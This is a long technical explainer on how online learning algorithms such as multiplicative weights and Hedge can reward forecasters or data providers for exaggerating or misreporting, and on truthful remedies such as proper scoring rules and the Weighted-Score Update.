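# When learning algorithms reward experts and data providers for withholding or misreporting information

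## What is an adaptive learner, and what do its sources want from it?

An adaptive learner is an algorithm that repeatedly makes predictions or choices and adjusts them based on past losses or rewards. Often its only information comes from its sources, which may be forecasters, polling firms, contractors or people who hand over their data. The learner keeps a score for each source and gives more influence to those with good scores. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) describes how the website FiveThirtyEight weighted pollsters partly by their past performance.

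If a learner bases trust, payment or selection on a source's past losses, the source may gain by exaggerating, waiting, doing worse than it could, or leaving data out. Whether it does gain depends on the exact rule the learner uses to adjust. Researchers have studied this question in online learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with repeated prediction, and in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules for self-interested participants.

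### The expert-advice game

The standard model is prediction with expert advice. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) introduces it with a stock whose price goes up or down each day. Every morning the learner predicts the direction, and a wrong prediction costs a dollar. The learner hears the opinions of "experts", who may know nothing or may all copy one another. Following the majority is unsafe because it can be wrong every day, so the learner gives each expert a weight and shrinks it after each of that expert's mistakes.

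In the more general version the experts give probabilities. One round of the game, in the form that Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, use, runs as follows:

1. Each expert holds a private belief b, the probability that some event will happen, and gives the learner a report p. The report may or may not equal the belief.
2. The learner makes its own prediction. It either picks one expert at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and copies that expert's report, or it takes the weighted average of all the reports.
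3. The outcome r becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.
4. The learner and every expert incur a loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the forecast was from the outcome.
5. The learner computes new weights.

Two formulas for the last step are common in the literature. The multiplicative-weights update is w ← w(1 − ηℓ), and the Hedge update is w ← w·exp(−ηℓ). The learning rate η controls how strongly one round's loss ℓ changes an expert's weight w. The two updates are nearly the same when η is small. An expert's share is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and the learner copies that expert with probability equal to its share.

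Suppose three experts forecast rain for three days. All start with weight 1, the loss is the squared error (p − r)², and η is 0.5. Under the multiplicative-weights update the figures come out like this:

| Day | | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rain) | report | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| | loss | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| | new weight | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.680 |
| | new share | 37.8% | 36.3% | 25.9% |
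| 2 (dry) | report | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | loss | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| | new weight | 0.816 | 0.936 | 0.595 |
| | new share | 34.8% | 39.9% | 25.4% |
| 3 (rain) | report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | loss | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| | new weight | 0.800 | 0.861 | 0.488 |
| | new share | 37.2% | 40.1% | 22.7% |

Expert A's first weight, for instance, is 1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.995. A leads after the first day but loses the lead on the second, when it forecasts a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry. Hedge's weights depend only on the experts' total losses, which are 0.41, 0.29 and 1.25. The final weights are 0.815, 0.865 and 0.535, or shares of about 37%, 39% and 24%.

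Step 2 uses a random choice because a learner that always follows the weighted majority can make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Randomising removes this factor of two, which no deterministic rule can do, as Arora and colleagues note in their survey. They trace this family of methods back to game theory in the early 1950s. In machine learning, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the weighted-majority algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire later generalised into Hedge.

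So far the learner has seen every report in every round, which is full feedback. Under bandit feedback it sees only the report of the expert it chose. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difference with two cases: an investor learns the next day how every stock did, including those not bought, whereas a doctor observes only the treatment the patient received. (The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".)

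A standard bandit algorithm, EXP3, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It estimates the chosen expert's loss as the actual loss divided by the probability of choosing that expert, and every other expert's loss as zero. An expert with a 25% chance of being chosen and a loss of 0.2 therefore gets an estimate of 0.8 if chosen and 0 if not, which averages to its actual loss of 0.2.

### Regret, and the forecasts it is measured against

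Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the single best expert in hindsight. In the rain example, a learner that copies one expert at random has an expected loss of about 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17 on the three days, or 0.63 in total. The best expert, B, has a total loss of 0.29, so the regret is 0.34.

For Hedge with K experts and T rounds, Seldin proves that the expected regret is at most √(2T ln K) if η is set to √(2 ln K / T). The proof follows the total weight of all the experts. Each round shrinks the total roughly in proportion to the learner's own loss, so a learner that does badly ends with a small total. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which is exp(−η × that expert's total loss). Putting the two facts together gives

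regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/2,

and the stated η balances the two terms.

With 3 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 47, or 0.047 per round. Over 100,000 rounds it is about 469, or less than 0.005 per round. Researchers call an algorithm "no regret" when its gap per round shrinks towards zero in this way. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With 300 experts instead of 3, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises only from 47 to 107.

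In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(T ln K). If every loss is the toss of a fair coin, any learner's expected loss is T/2, but with enough experts, one of them will by luck lose about √(½T ln K) less. Under bandit feedback, the corresponding bound for EXP3 is √(2KT ln K), whose order is larger by a factor of √K.

These guarantees require no assumptions about the outcomes. Arora and colleagues point out that the events may be correlated in any way, and may even depend on the current weights. The bounds still hold when experts are dishonest, but the benchmark consists of the losses on the experts' reports, so if the reports get worse, the benchmark does too.

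Suppose every expert correctly believes each day that the chance of rain is 0.7, and it rains on 700 of 1,000 days, but they all report 1. The learner copies them and incurs a total squared loss of 300. Each expert's reports incur the same loss, so the learner's regret is zero. Had the learner received and copied their beliefs instead, its loss would have been 700 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.49 = 210. The difference of 90 is belief regret, which Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, define as the learner's total loss minus the total loss that the best expert's true beliefs would have incurred. Here it averages 0.09 per round, and this average doesn't shrink with more rounds.

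The √(T ln K) bound therefore applies to what the experts know only if they report honestly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers write that guarantees against reported losses "are not immediately meaningful" once experts act in their own interest. An algorithm is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if honest reporting is each expert's best strategy. Freeman and colleagues observe that ordinary regret and belief regret are equal under such an algorithm. Under any other algorithm, belief regret can be higher or lower than ordinary regret. It is lower when the experts' beliefs are poor and their misreports happen to be closer to the outcomes.

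### Proper losses

Part of the remedy lies in how the learner measures error. A loss is proper if a forecaster, judging by its own belief, expects the lowest loss when it reports that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared loss is strictly proper. For an expert with belief b who reports p,

expected loss = b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²
= p² − 2bp + b
= (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

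The term b(1 − b) does not depend on the report, and (p − b)² reaches its minimum of zero when p = b. An expert whose belief is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9, and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Glenn Brier proposed the squared rule in 1950 to verify weather forecasts. The electricity-market paper *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) notes that a strictly proper rule governs what people report given what they know, but not how much they know, so a badly informed forecaster will honestly report bad beliefs. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster only wants a low expected loss, but many sources have other goals.

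### What a source may want

The simplest motive for a source is to have a high weight. A high weight can be valuable as a reputation, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention that a pollster with a poor public rating can lose future business. In their model, each expert chooses the report that maximizes its expected weight after the round.

Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative. Doubling everyone's weight leaves each expert with the same influence as before, so in their model experts care about share. In the rain table, expert B's weight falls and its share rises on all three days, because the other experts lose more on average. An expert that wants a larger share therefore has to consider its rivals' losses as well as its own.

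Sources also differ in how far ahead they look. A myopic expert cares only about the next round. Komiyama and colleagues allow for any pattern of preferences over future rounds. In round t, an expert attaches some value to being selected in each later round and maximises the expected total. An expert competing for a single prize at the end of a contest values only the final selection.

The learner may pay a fixed sum directly to whichever source it selects, which gives sources an incentive to be selected. It may also pay them according to their accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that forecasters who receive their proper scores as cash maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

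Some sources perform a task instead of giving forecasts. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models a principal who hires one of several agents, such as contractors or investment managers, in each round. The chosen agent produces value v, passes on an amount x, and keeps the remaining v − x. Passing on more makes the principal more likely to hire the agent again but leaves the agent with less in the current round. As with misreported forecasts, ordinary regret is not very informative here, because if every agent keeps nearly everything, even the best agent in hindsight has delivered almost nothing.

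Finally, a source may care about the prediction or the decision based on it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite work by Craig Boutilier on experts who have a stake in what a decision maker does with their advice. They also cite Ofer Dekel and colleagues, who study regression (fitting a curve to data) when each participant holds a private data set and wants the curve to fit it. Such a participant would accept less accuracy elsewhere to bring the curve closer to its own data.

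### What a source can do about it

The most studied manipulation is misreporting, in which a source gives a report p that differs from its belief b. A source can also withhold information without stating anything false, by staying silent, delaying, performing below its ability, or leaving data out.

The formal game separates withholding from misreporting less clearly than ordinary speech does. Under the five steps above, every expert must report a number in every round, so no one can stay silent. A forecaster who withholds fresh news can only repeat yesterday's number, which counts as a misreport in the model. Studying delay itself requires adding something to the game, such as a right to abstain or a choice of when to report.

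Underperformance is hard to detect. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, the principal sees the amount x but learns nothing about v, so an agent who could deliver 1 but delivers 0.6 looks the same as an agent whose best is 0.6.

People can also alter or omit the data a learner relies on. Someone who opens extra lines of credit to raise their credit score changes the input without becoming more likely to repay. The electricity-market paper treats a day-ahead power market as an estimator fitted to demand reports, and the players' reports depend on how the market will use them.

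Bayarri and DeGroot studied this problem in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (1989), before most of the algorithms existed. They take the perspective of one of several experts who must each give a decision maker a probability distribution for some quantity. The decision maker starts with a weight for each expert and updates it once the quantity is known. If the update follows Bayes' rule, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened. This is the Hedge update with η = 1 and the loss −ln p, where p here is that probability.

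Bayarri and DeGroot assume that an expert will try to maximise its updated weight, and so will not necessarily report its honest predictive distribution. They work out the expert's best reports under different assumptions about what it knows of the others' reports and how much it values additional weight, and identify the only utility functions for which honesty is always optimal. As Roughgarden and Schrijvers note, the paper came before the work on low-regret learning, and it gives the decision maker no guarantee of accuracy over time.

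## Why would an expert exaggerate to gain weight?

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) found that if a learner measures error as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an expert gains weight by reporting 0 or 1, however unsure it is.

Their motivating example was FiveThirtyEight's public pollster ratings. The ratings data included each poll's error, defined as the absolute difference between the poll's margin and the actual margin, and whether the poll had the right winner ahead. Morris's *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538* describes a later version that combined absolute error with bias and transparency. Disney closed the site in March 2025, according to CJR's *Super Model* (2025), but the practice continues. Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of FiveThirtyEight's founder Nate Silver, rates pollsters partly on past accuracy and gives those with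 better ratings more influence in its polling averages. Pollsters also advertise their ratings. For example, Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2 in annual national pollster* (2026) announces the poll's place among more than 500 pollsters.

### The best report under absolute loss

The experts in the model maximise their expected weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by a factor f(p, r), which depends only on that expert's report p and the outcome r. The standard multiplicative-weights update uses the factor 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round and η is the learning rate. A deterministic learner predicts that the event will happen if the weighted average of the reports is above ½, and a randomised learner makes that prediction with probability equal to the average.

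Under absolute loss, ℓ = |p − r|, so an expert with belief b expects the factor

b[1 − η(1 − p)] + (1 − b)[1 − ηp]
= 1 − ηb + η(2b − 1)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is always at one end. The line slopes upwards if b is above ½, making 1 the best report, and downwards if b is below ½, making 0 the best report. Even an expert with belief 0.49 does best by reporting 0, although the slope is only −0.02η. With η = 0.5, that expert's expected factor is 0.7501 for an honest report and 0.755 for a report of 0. An expert with belief 0.3 gains more by reporting 0, which raises the expected factor from 0.79 to 0.85.

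In general, a forecaster minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median of its distribution. When the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, the median is the more likely of the two.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with two experts of equal weight, one with belief 0.49 and the other with belief 1. Their average belief is 0.745, which clearly favours the event. But the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the average report is 0.5 and the learner must break a tie. The learner cannot distinguish an expert who is almost undecided from one who is certain that the event won't happen.

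### Which updates are truthful

A proper scoring rule is a proper loss with the sign reversed, so higher values are better. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that an update is truthful exactly when its factor f is a proper scoring rule.

The proof is short. An expert with current weight w and belief b expects its next weight to be

w × [b·f(p, 1) + (1 − b)·f(p, 0)].

The current weight is positive and the report cannot change it, so the expert maximises the expression in brackets. The update is truthful if p = b maximises that expression for every belief b, which is the definition of a proper scoring rule. If p = b is always the only maximiser, the rule is strictly proper. The factor must also be positive and bounded. Any bounded proper scoring rule can be rescaled to meet this requirement and stay proper, because multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change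 which report is best.

With squared loss, the standard factor 1 − η(p − r)² passes this test because squared loss is strictly proper, so a designer can keep the standard multiplicative-weights algorithm unchanged.

However, a proper loss does not make every update truthful. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning with bandit feedback*, note that Hedge is not truthful even in this model. Hedge multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−η(p − r)²), which is not a proper scoring rule, although the squared loss in the exponent is proper. An expert with belief 0.7 does best to report about 0.75 when η = 0.5 and about 0.71 when η = 0.1.

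The Bayesian update that Bayarri and DeGroot considered is a more extreme case. It multiplies an expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, this factor is 1 − |p − r|, the same as in the standard update under absolute loss with η = 1. An expert who maximises its expected weight in the present model would therefore report only 0 or 1 to a Bayesian learner.

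The equivalence also rules out gains from collusion. Suppose a group of experts coordinates its reports and shares any weight it gains. The group's expected total is the sum of its members' expected weights, even though they all forecast the same event. Each member's weight depends only on that member's report, and honesty maximises its expected value under a proper scoring rule, so no joint plan can raise the expected total. In auctions, by contrast, mechanisms that make honesty optimal for individual bidders often fail once the bidders collude.

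This argument depends on experts caring about their weight rather than their share of the total weight. A referee of the paper by Roughgarden and Schrijvers pointed out that the argument may fail if the weights have to sum to 1, since one expert's report then affects the other experts' weights.

### Worst cases under absolute loss

Absolute loss matters when a learner has to make a yes-or-no choice and all mistakes are equally bad. If the learner chooses "yes" with probability q, its absolute loss, |q − r|, is its chance of being wrong. When experts are honest, the standard algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice the best expert's if the algorithm is deterministic, and about equal to the best expert's if it is randomised. Roughgarden and Schrijvers ask what happens to these ratios when experts are self-interested. They measure the best expert by its true loss, which is the loss it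 would have incurred by reporting its beliefs.

With the standard deterministic algorithm, the learner's loss can be as much as 4 times the best expert's true loss. Suppose one of two experts always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's choice. After 1,000 rounds the learner has been wrong 1,000 times. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one has been wrong at most 500 times. Now suppose each expert was certain whenever it was right, and its belief was only just on the wrong side of ½ whenever it was wrong. These beliefs lead to the same reports. The better expert's true loss is then at most about 500 × ½ = 250, a quarter of the learner's.

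Over a long run, the learner's loss cannot be much more than 4 times that of the best expert's beliefs. An exaggerated report loses 1 only when the expert's belief was on the wrong side of ½, and that belief would have lost at least ½. The exaggerated reports therefore lose at most twice as much as the beliefs, and the learner loses at most about twice as much as the best reports.

To restore honesty, Roughgarden and Schrijvers replace the standard factor with one based on the spherical scoring rule:

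f(p, r) = 1 − η[1 − (1 − |p − r|) / √(p² + (1 − p)²)].

The fraction is the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome, divided by the length of the report vector (p, 1 − p). Its expected value is the length of the projection of the belief vector (b, 1 − b) onto the report vector. This is greatest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens when p = b. An expert with belief 0.7 expects a score of 0.762 from reporting 0.7, 0.729 from reporting 0.9 and 0.7 from reporting 1.

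The deterministic algorithm with this factor loses at most 2 + √2 (about 3.41) times as much as the best expert in the long run. The proof tracks the total weight, as the proof for Hedge does. Whenever the learner is wrong, the weighted average of the reports favoured the wrong outcome at least as much as the right one, so the total weight is multiplied by at most 1 − 0.293η. The best expert's weight is multiplied by at least 1 − η for each unit of its true loss. The total is always at least the best expert's weight, so the learner makes at most about 1/0.293 = 3.41 mistakes per unit of the best expert's loss.

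Their randomised algorithm updates weights with the factor 1 − η(p − r)², which is based on the Brier score, but the learner's own loss is still absolute. This mismatch is a problem when experts are nearly certain and right. If every expert reports 0.9 and the event happens, a learner that predicts 0.9 has an absolute loss of 0.1, while each expert's squared loss is only 0.01. The weights then fall too little for the usual proof to limit the learner's losses.

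To solve this, the learner rounds its prediction to 0 if the weighted average is at most 0.382 and to 1 if it is above 0.618, and otherwise uses the average as its probability. A fully wrong prediction then requires the average to be at least 0.618 away from the outcome, which makes the weighted squared loss at least 0.618² = 0.382. In the middle range, the learner's loss ℓ is at least 0.382, so the weighted squared loss is at least ℓ² ≥ 0.382ℓ. The weights fall in proportion to the weighted squared loss, which in both cases is at least 0.382 times the learner's loss, so the algorithm's loss is guaranteed to be at most 1/0.382, or about 2.62, times the best expert's loss.

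The standard randomised algorithm has a better guarantee than this even though its experts exaggerate, so restoring honesty does not by itself ensure a better worst case. The algorithm loses about as much as the best reports, which lose at most twice as much as the beliefs, so its loss is at most about twice that of the beliefs.

| Algorithm | Reports | Worst-case ratio with self-interested experts | Ratio with honest experts |
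|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, deterministic | exaggerated | 4 | 2 |
| Spherical, deterministic | honest | between 2.2 and 3.41 | the same |
| Standard, randomised | exaggerated | 2 | 1 |
| Brier-based, randomised | honest | between 1.125 and 2.62 | the same |

### Why the regret does not vanish

The truthful algorithms have lower figures because rewarding honesty conflicts with measuring accuracy by absolute loss. If an expert believes an event has probability ½, a strictly proper scoring rule must give the expert a higher expected score for reporting ½ than for reporting 0 or 1. Otherwise, the expert would have no strict incentive to be honest. Under absolute loss, all three reports have the same expected loss of ½. A truthful learner therefore gives more weight to an expert who always reports ½ than to one who always reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time, although both have the same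 absolute loss.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers call the size of this advantage the scoring rule gap, γ. On a scale where a fully wrong report scores 0 and a fully right one scores 1, γ is the amount by which the score for reporting ½ exceeds ½. The gap is 0.25 for the Brier rule and about 0.207 for the spherical rule.

An adversary can exploit the gap with three experts. Take the deterministic spherical algorithm with a small learning rate, and let the outcome always be the opposite of the learner's choice:

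1. For 1,000 rounds, expert A reports ½, B reports 0 and C reports 1. B and C are each wrong 500 times, so all three experts have a loss of 500. The learner has a loss of 1,000. Because of the gap, A now has the highest weight.
2. For another 100 rounds, A is certain of the wrong outcome, B is certain of the right one, and C reports ½. A's weight falls but stays above B's, so the learner follows A and is wrong every time.

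The learner ends with a loss of 1,100 and B with 500, a ratio of 2.2. For any symmetric strictly proper rule, the same construction gives a ratio of at least 2 + 1/⌈1/γ⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This bound is 2.25 for the Brier rule. Rules that treat the two outcomes differently have a similar weakness, because two experts who always disagree can have equal losses but unequal weights, and the learner then follows the wrong one.

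Randomising cannot remove the excess. In each round that the deterministic learner loses in these examples, at least half the weighted opinion is on the wrong side, so a randomised learner still has an expected loss of at least ½. The ratio of its loss to the best expert's is therefore at least half the deterministic ratio. If the deterministic ratio exceeds 2 by a fixed amount, the randomised ratio exceeds 1 by at least half that amount, and the learner's regret grows in proportion to the best expert's loss. For the Brier rule, the learner's worst-case loss is at least 12.5% higher than the best expert's, however many rounds it plays.

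In mechanism design, the revelation principle usually implies that an algorithm that tolerates lies can do no better than a truthful one. Given any mechanism A under which people lie, one can build a mechanism B that asks for their true information and then gives A the lies they would have told. B is truthful and performs exactly as A does, so any limit on truthful mechanisms applies to all mechanisms.

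The shortcut fails here because a report both determines the expert's future weight and enters the learner's prediction. In the example with beliefs 0.49 and 1, the original algorithm averages the reports 0 and 1 and gets a tie. A truthful algorithm in the same class could reproduce the weights, but it would average the beliefs and predict that the event will happen. Because the two algorithms make different predictions, a limit on one does not directly imply a limit on the other.

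Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore prove the result for untruthful algorithms separately. They describe each update by a function ρ that gives the best report ρ(b) for every belief b, and they assume that each belief has a single best report. The proof covers two kinds of function:

- If ρ is not strictly increasing, some belief leads to a report at least as high as the report from a higher belief. The learner then cannot recover the order of the two beliefs, and an argument like the one for the ratio of 4 applies. The standard update under absolute loss belongs here.
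- If ρ is strictly increasing and continuous, the factor f(ρ(b), r), seen as a function of the belief, is itself a proper scoring rule. The three-expert argument then carries over, apart from some special cases that have their own proofs.

The theorem does not cover strictly increasing functions with jumps, algorithms in which one expert's new weight depends on another's report, or algorithms whose prediction is not based on the weighted average of the reports. No algorithm it covers has vanishing regret under absolute loss when the experts want weight, whereas the standard randomised algorithm does when they are honest.

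### Results on simulated data

The examples above need outcomes that always go against the learner. To test less adversarial data, Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts, each with a 10% chance of switching between a good state and a bad state in every round. A fair coin decided each outcome. The probability an expert put on the wrong outcome averaged about 0.2 in the good state and was equally likely to be any value between ½ and 1 in the bad state. The experts reported honestly to the truthful algorithms and rounded their beliefs to 0 or 1 for the standard one. All the algorithms were randomised.

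The truthful algorithms came within 5% of the best expert's loss after 2,000 rounds. After 200,000 rounds, their loss was about 1.003 times the best expert's, while the standard algorithm's was still 1.14 times as large. The Brier rule, the spherical rule and a third proper rule performed similarly, which led Roughgarden and Schrijvers to suggest that eliciting honest beliefs matters more than the choice of rule.

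The 1.14 can be calculated without running the simulation. An expert spends half its time in each state, so its beliefs have an average loss of (0.199 + 0.75)/2 = 0.474. Once it rounds its beliefs, it is wrong in 8.2% of the good rounds and all of the bad ones, for an average loss of 0.541, which is 1.14 times as large. Since all ten experts follow the same process, their average losses are nearly equal in the long run, and a learner that picked one at random would do about as well as the best expert. The experiment therefore measures well how much exaggeration increases loss, but it is an easy test of whether a learner can find a good expert.

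Rounding increases the expert's loss only in the bad state, where the expert favours the wrong outcome and rounding turns a moderate error into a complete one. In the good state, rounding reduces the expert's average loss from 0.199 to 0.082. More generally, suppose that events to which an expert gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A learner that copies the expert's honest report will choose wrongly with probability 0.42, and one that copies the exaggerated report will do so with probability 0.30. Exaggeration by a single well-calibrated expert therefore helps a learner that wants a low absolute loss. It does harm when beliefs are badly calibrated, or when the learner needs to combine several opinions and can no longer tell how confident each expert is.

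### If the designer can choose squared loss

Another referee asked why anyone would use an improper loss, since research on eliciting forecasts recommends performance measures that reward honesty. If the designer's goal is a low squared loss, this objection is decisive within the model. The standard algorithm is then truthful, its regret against the experts' beliefs is of order √(T ln K), and none of the bad ratios apply.

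The same referee doubted the FiveThirtyEight example. Pollsters report vote shares, not the probability of a win, and the outcome is also a share. A pollster who thinks the true margin is equally likely to be above or below 4 points minimises its expected absolute error by reporting 4. Absolute loss still elicits the median, but here the median is in the middle of the range. Pollsters may have other reasons to misreport, but this theorem does not predict that they will exaggerate. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* describes the opposite tendency, a growing reluctance to publish results that differ from other polls.

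The theorem is more relevant to a designer who has to make yes-or-no choices and for whom every mistake is equally bad. Such a designer can still score the experts by squared loss, as the Brier-based algorithm does. But the designer's own losses remain absolute, so the guarantee of vanishing regret no longer holds. In practice, how much this matters depends on how closely the data resemble the three-expert example, in which an expert stays undecided for a long time and is then repeatedly certain and wrong. The simulation suggests that the effect can be negligible on milder data.

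Requiring that honesty be each expert's best strategy rules out some efficient algorithms, even under squared loss. Freeman and colleagues note that if experts are honest, a suitably tuned Hedge that averages their reports has regret of order ln K under squared loss, which does not grow with the number of rounds. But honesty is not always an expert's best strategy under this algorithm, so the guarantee covers the experts' reports, not their beliefs. Under the standard algorithm with squared loss, honesty is the best strategy only for experts who value weight itself, not for those who compete for a share of influence.

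## Why do experts still misreport when they compete for a share of influence?

An expert's share of influence depends on its rivals' losses as well as its own. Under the standard multiplicative-weights algorithm, an expert can therefore raise its share by misreporting its belief based on how its rivals would do under each outcome. This is true even with squared loss, which keeps experts honest when they care only about their own weight, not their share.

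In the model of Freeman and colleagues, each expert chooses its report to maximise its expected share in the next round, which is its chance of being copied in that round. An algorithm counts as truthful only if honest reporting maximises this share whatever the other experts report and whatever happened in earlier rounds. One of their motivating cases is the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a US government forecasting contest. The project rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with perks such as paid conference travel, so a forecaster's standing relative to the others mattered.

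### An example with three experts

Three experts start with weight 1. The learner uses the update w ← w(1 − ηℓ) with squared loss and η = 0.5. One expert has belief 0.5, and its two rivals both report 0. If the event happens, each rival has a loss of 1 and drops to a weight of 0.5, so the rivals' total is 1. If it does not happen, they lose nothing and their total stays at 2. An expert who reports p therefore expects a share of

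½ · [1 − ½(1 − p)²] / [2 − ½(1 − p)²] + ½ · [1 − ½p²] / [3 − ½p²].

The best report is about 0.533:

| | Report 0.5 | Report 0.533 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight if the event happens | 0.875 | 0.891 |
| Share if the event happens | 46.67% | 47.12% |
| Weight if it does not | 0.875 | 0.858 |
| Share if it does not | 30.43% | 30.02% |
| Expected weight | 0.8750 | 0.8745 |
| Expected share | 38.551% | 38.568% |

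The misreport lowers the expert's expected weight, as it must under a proper loss, but raises its expected share, because the same extra weight adds more share under one outcome than under the other. If the expert has weight w and its rivals have R in total, its share is w/(w + R), which rises with w at the rate R/(w + R)². At the honest report, this rate is 0.284 if the event happens and 0.242 if it does not. The expert therefore misreports in the direction that gives it more weight if the event happens and less if it does not.

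An expert sometimes does best by misreporting towards its rivals' reports. For a given w, the rate is highest when R equals w, so extra weight adds most to an expert's share when its rivals' combined weight equals its own. With one rival in the example instead of two, the expert would hold 64% of the total weight if the event happened, and extra weight would add less to its share in that case. Its best report would then be about 0.486, slightly towards the rival's report of 0.

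An expert therefore has to guess its rivals' reports before it knows which way to lie. Freeman and colleagues give this burden as one reason for wanting truthful algorithms, apart from any damage to the learner's predictions. They show that the problem also occurs under gradient descent, another standard method besides multiplicative weights. There, an expert with a 10% share and a belief of 0.6 does better by reporting 0.61 when its nine rivals all report 0.

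### How much the lie is worth

In the three-expert example, misreporting raises the expert's chance of being copied by less than 0.0002, or one extra selection in about 5,700 such rounds. The learner also loses little, since the expected squared loss of the expert's report, by the expert's own belief, rises from 0.25 to 0.2511. If finding out what its rivals would say took any effort, an expert might reasonably not bother. The example proves that the standard algorithm is not truthful, but it is weak evidence that this does harm.

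The incentive is larger when, for example, the expert faces 999 rivals who all report 0. If the event happens, the total weight falls by almost half, so a unit of weight makes up almost twice as large a share as it otherwise would. The expert's best report is about 0.67, which raises its expected share 1.6% above what honest reporting would give, compared with 0.05% when there were two rivals. Misreporting also raises the expected squared loss of its report by 0.028.

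A lower learning rate weakens the incentive because the total weight varies less between outcomes. With η = 0.1, the best report is about 0.508 against two rivals and 0.526 against 999. The regret bounds require a smaller η in longer games, so profitable misreports also get smaller. Some later work therefore aims only for approximate truthfulness, but exact truthfulness is achievable for experts who care only about the next round.

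### Wagering mechanisms

The solution comes from research on betting. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, consider a group of people who want to learn one another's honest forecasts but have no sponsor to pay for accuracy. Each player reports a probability and puts a wager into a common pot. Once the outcome is known, a fixed rule divides the pot among them. In their weighted-score mechanism, a player with wager m and loss ℓ receives

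m × (1 + average loss − ℓ),

where the average covers all players, including this one, in proportion to their wagers. The loss must be strictly proper and lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose three players wager $100, $200 and $100 and report a 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 chance of rain. It rains, so their squared losses are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, and the average weighted by wager is 0.2075. They receive $119.75, $223.50 and $56.75, which add up to the original $400. Players whose squared loss is below the average make a profit, which comes from the wagers of players whose loss is above it.

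A player's own loss ℓ enters the formula directly and also through the average. If M is the total wagered, these together subtract m(1 − m/M)ℓ from the payout. The multiplier m(1 − m/M) does not depend on the player's report or on whether it rains. Nothing else in the formula depends on the report, so the player maximises its expected payout by minimising its expected loss. Under a proper loss, it does this by reporting its belief.

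Lambert and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, a group of players maximises its total expected payout only if every member is honest. Collusion therefore doesn't benefit the group, even though the payouts here have a fixed total, which the weights in the previous section's argument against collusion did not.

There is not much freedom to design a different mechanism. Lambert and colleagues prove that, among rules with smooth payouts, only weighted-score mechanisms have all of the following properties:

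- The payouts always add up to the wagers.
- Players' identities do not affect their payouts.
- Honesty is each player's best strategy.
- A player who raises its own expected payout by changing its report never raises anyone else's.
- Players with the same report cannot gain by splitting or merging their accounts.

The only remaining choice is the proper loss, which may depend on the total amount wagered. As a result, no player can more than double its money. An alternative rule allows higher returns by multiplying each wager by the player's score, then dividing by the total so that the payouts again add up to the pot. This rule is not truthful. It is the multiplicative-weights algorithm in another form, with shares as wagers and 1 − ηℓ as the score.

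Under the dividing rule, having little influence on the total is not enough to make an expert report almost truthfully. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the rule may be nearly truthful in large groups because each player then has little influence. But in the example with 999 rivals, the expert has almost no influence on the total and still profits from a large misreport, solely because the total depends on the outcome.

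### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues turn the wagering mechanism into a learning algorithm by treating each expert's share of influence as money. In every round, the experts bet their shares, and the payouts become their new shares. Since the payouts add up to the wagers, the shares always sum to 1 and the learner never has to divide them by their total.

Betting the entire share would be too risky. An expert with a 1% share who was completely wrong while everyone else was right would fall to 0.01%, and might need a very long time to recover. Freeman and colleagues therefore let each expert bet only a fraction η of its share π and keep the rest:

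π ← ηπ(1 + average loss − ℓ) + (1 − η)π
= π(1 − η(ℓ − average loss)).

This is the Weighted-Score Update (WSU). With η = 0.1, the unlucky expert would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. The formula looks like the multiplicative-weights update, except that it uses the expert's loss relative to the share-weighted average. WSU is truthful because an expert's report does not affect the part of its share that it keeps, and the wagering mechanism rewards honesty on the rest. In the three-expert example, the expert with belief 0.5 expects a share of 0.3611 if it is honest and 0.3610 if it reports 0.533.

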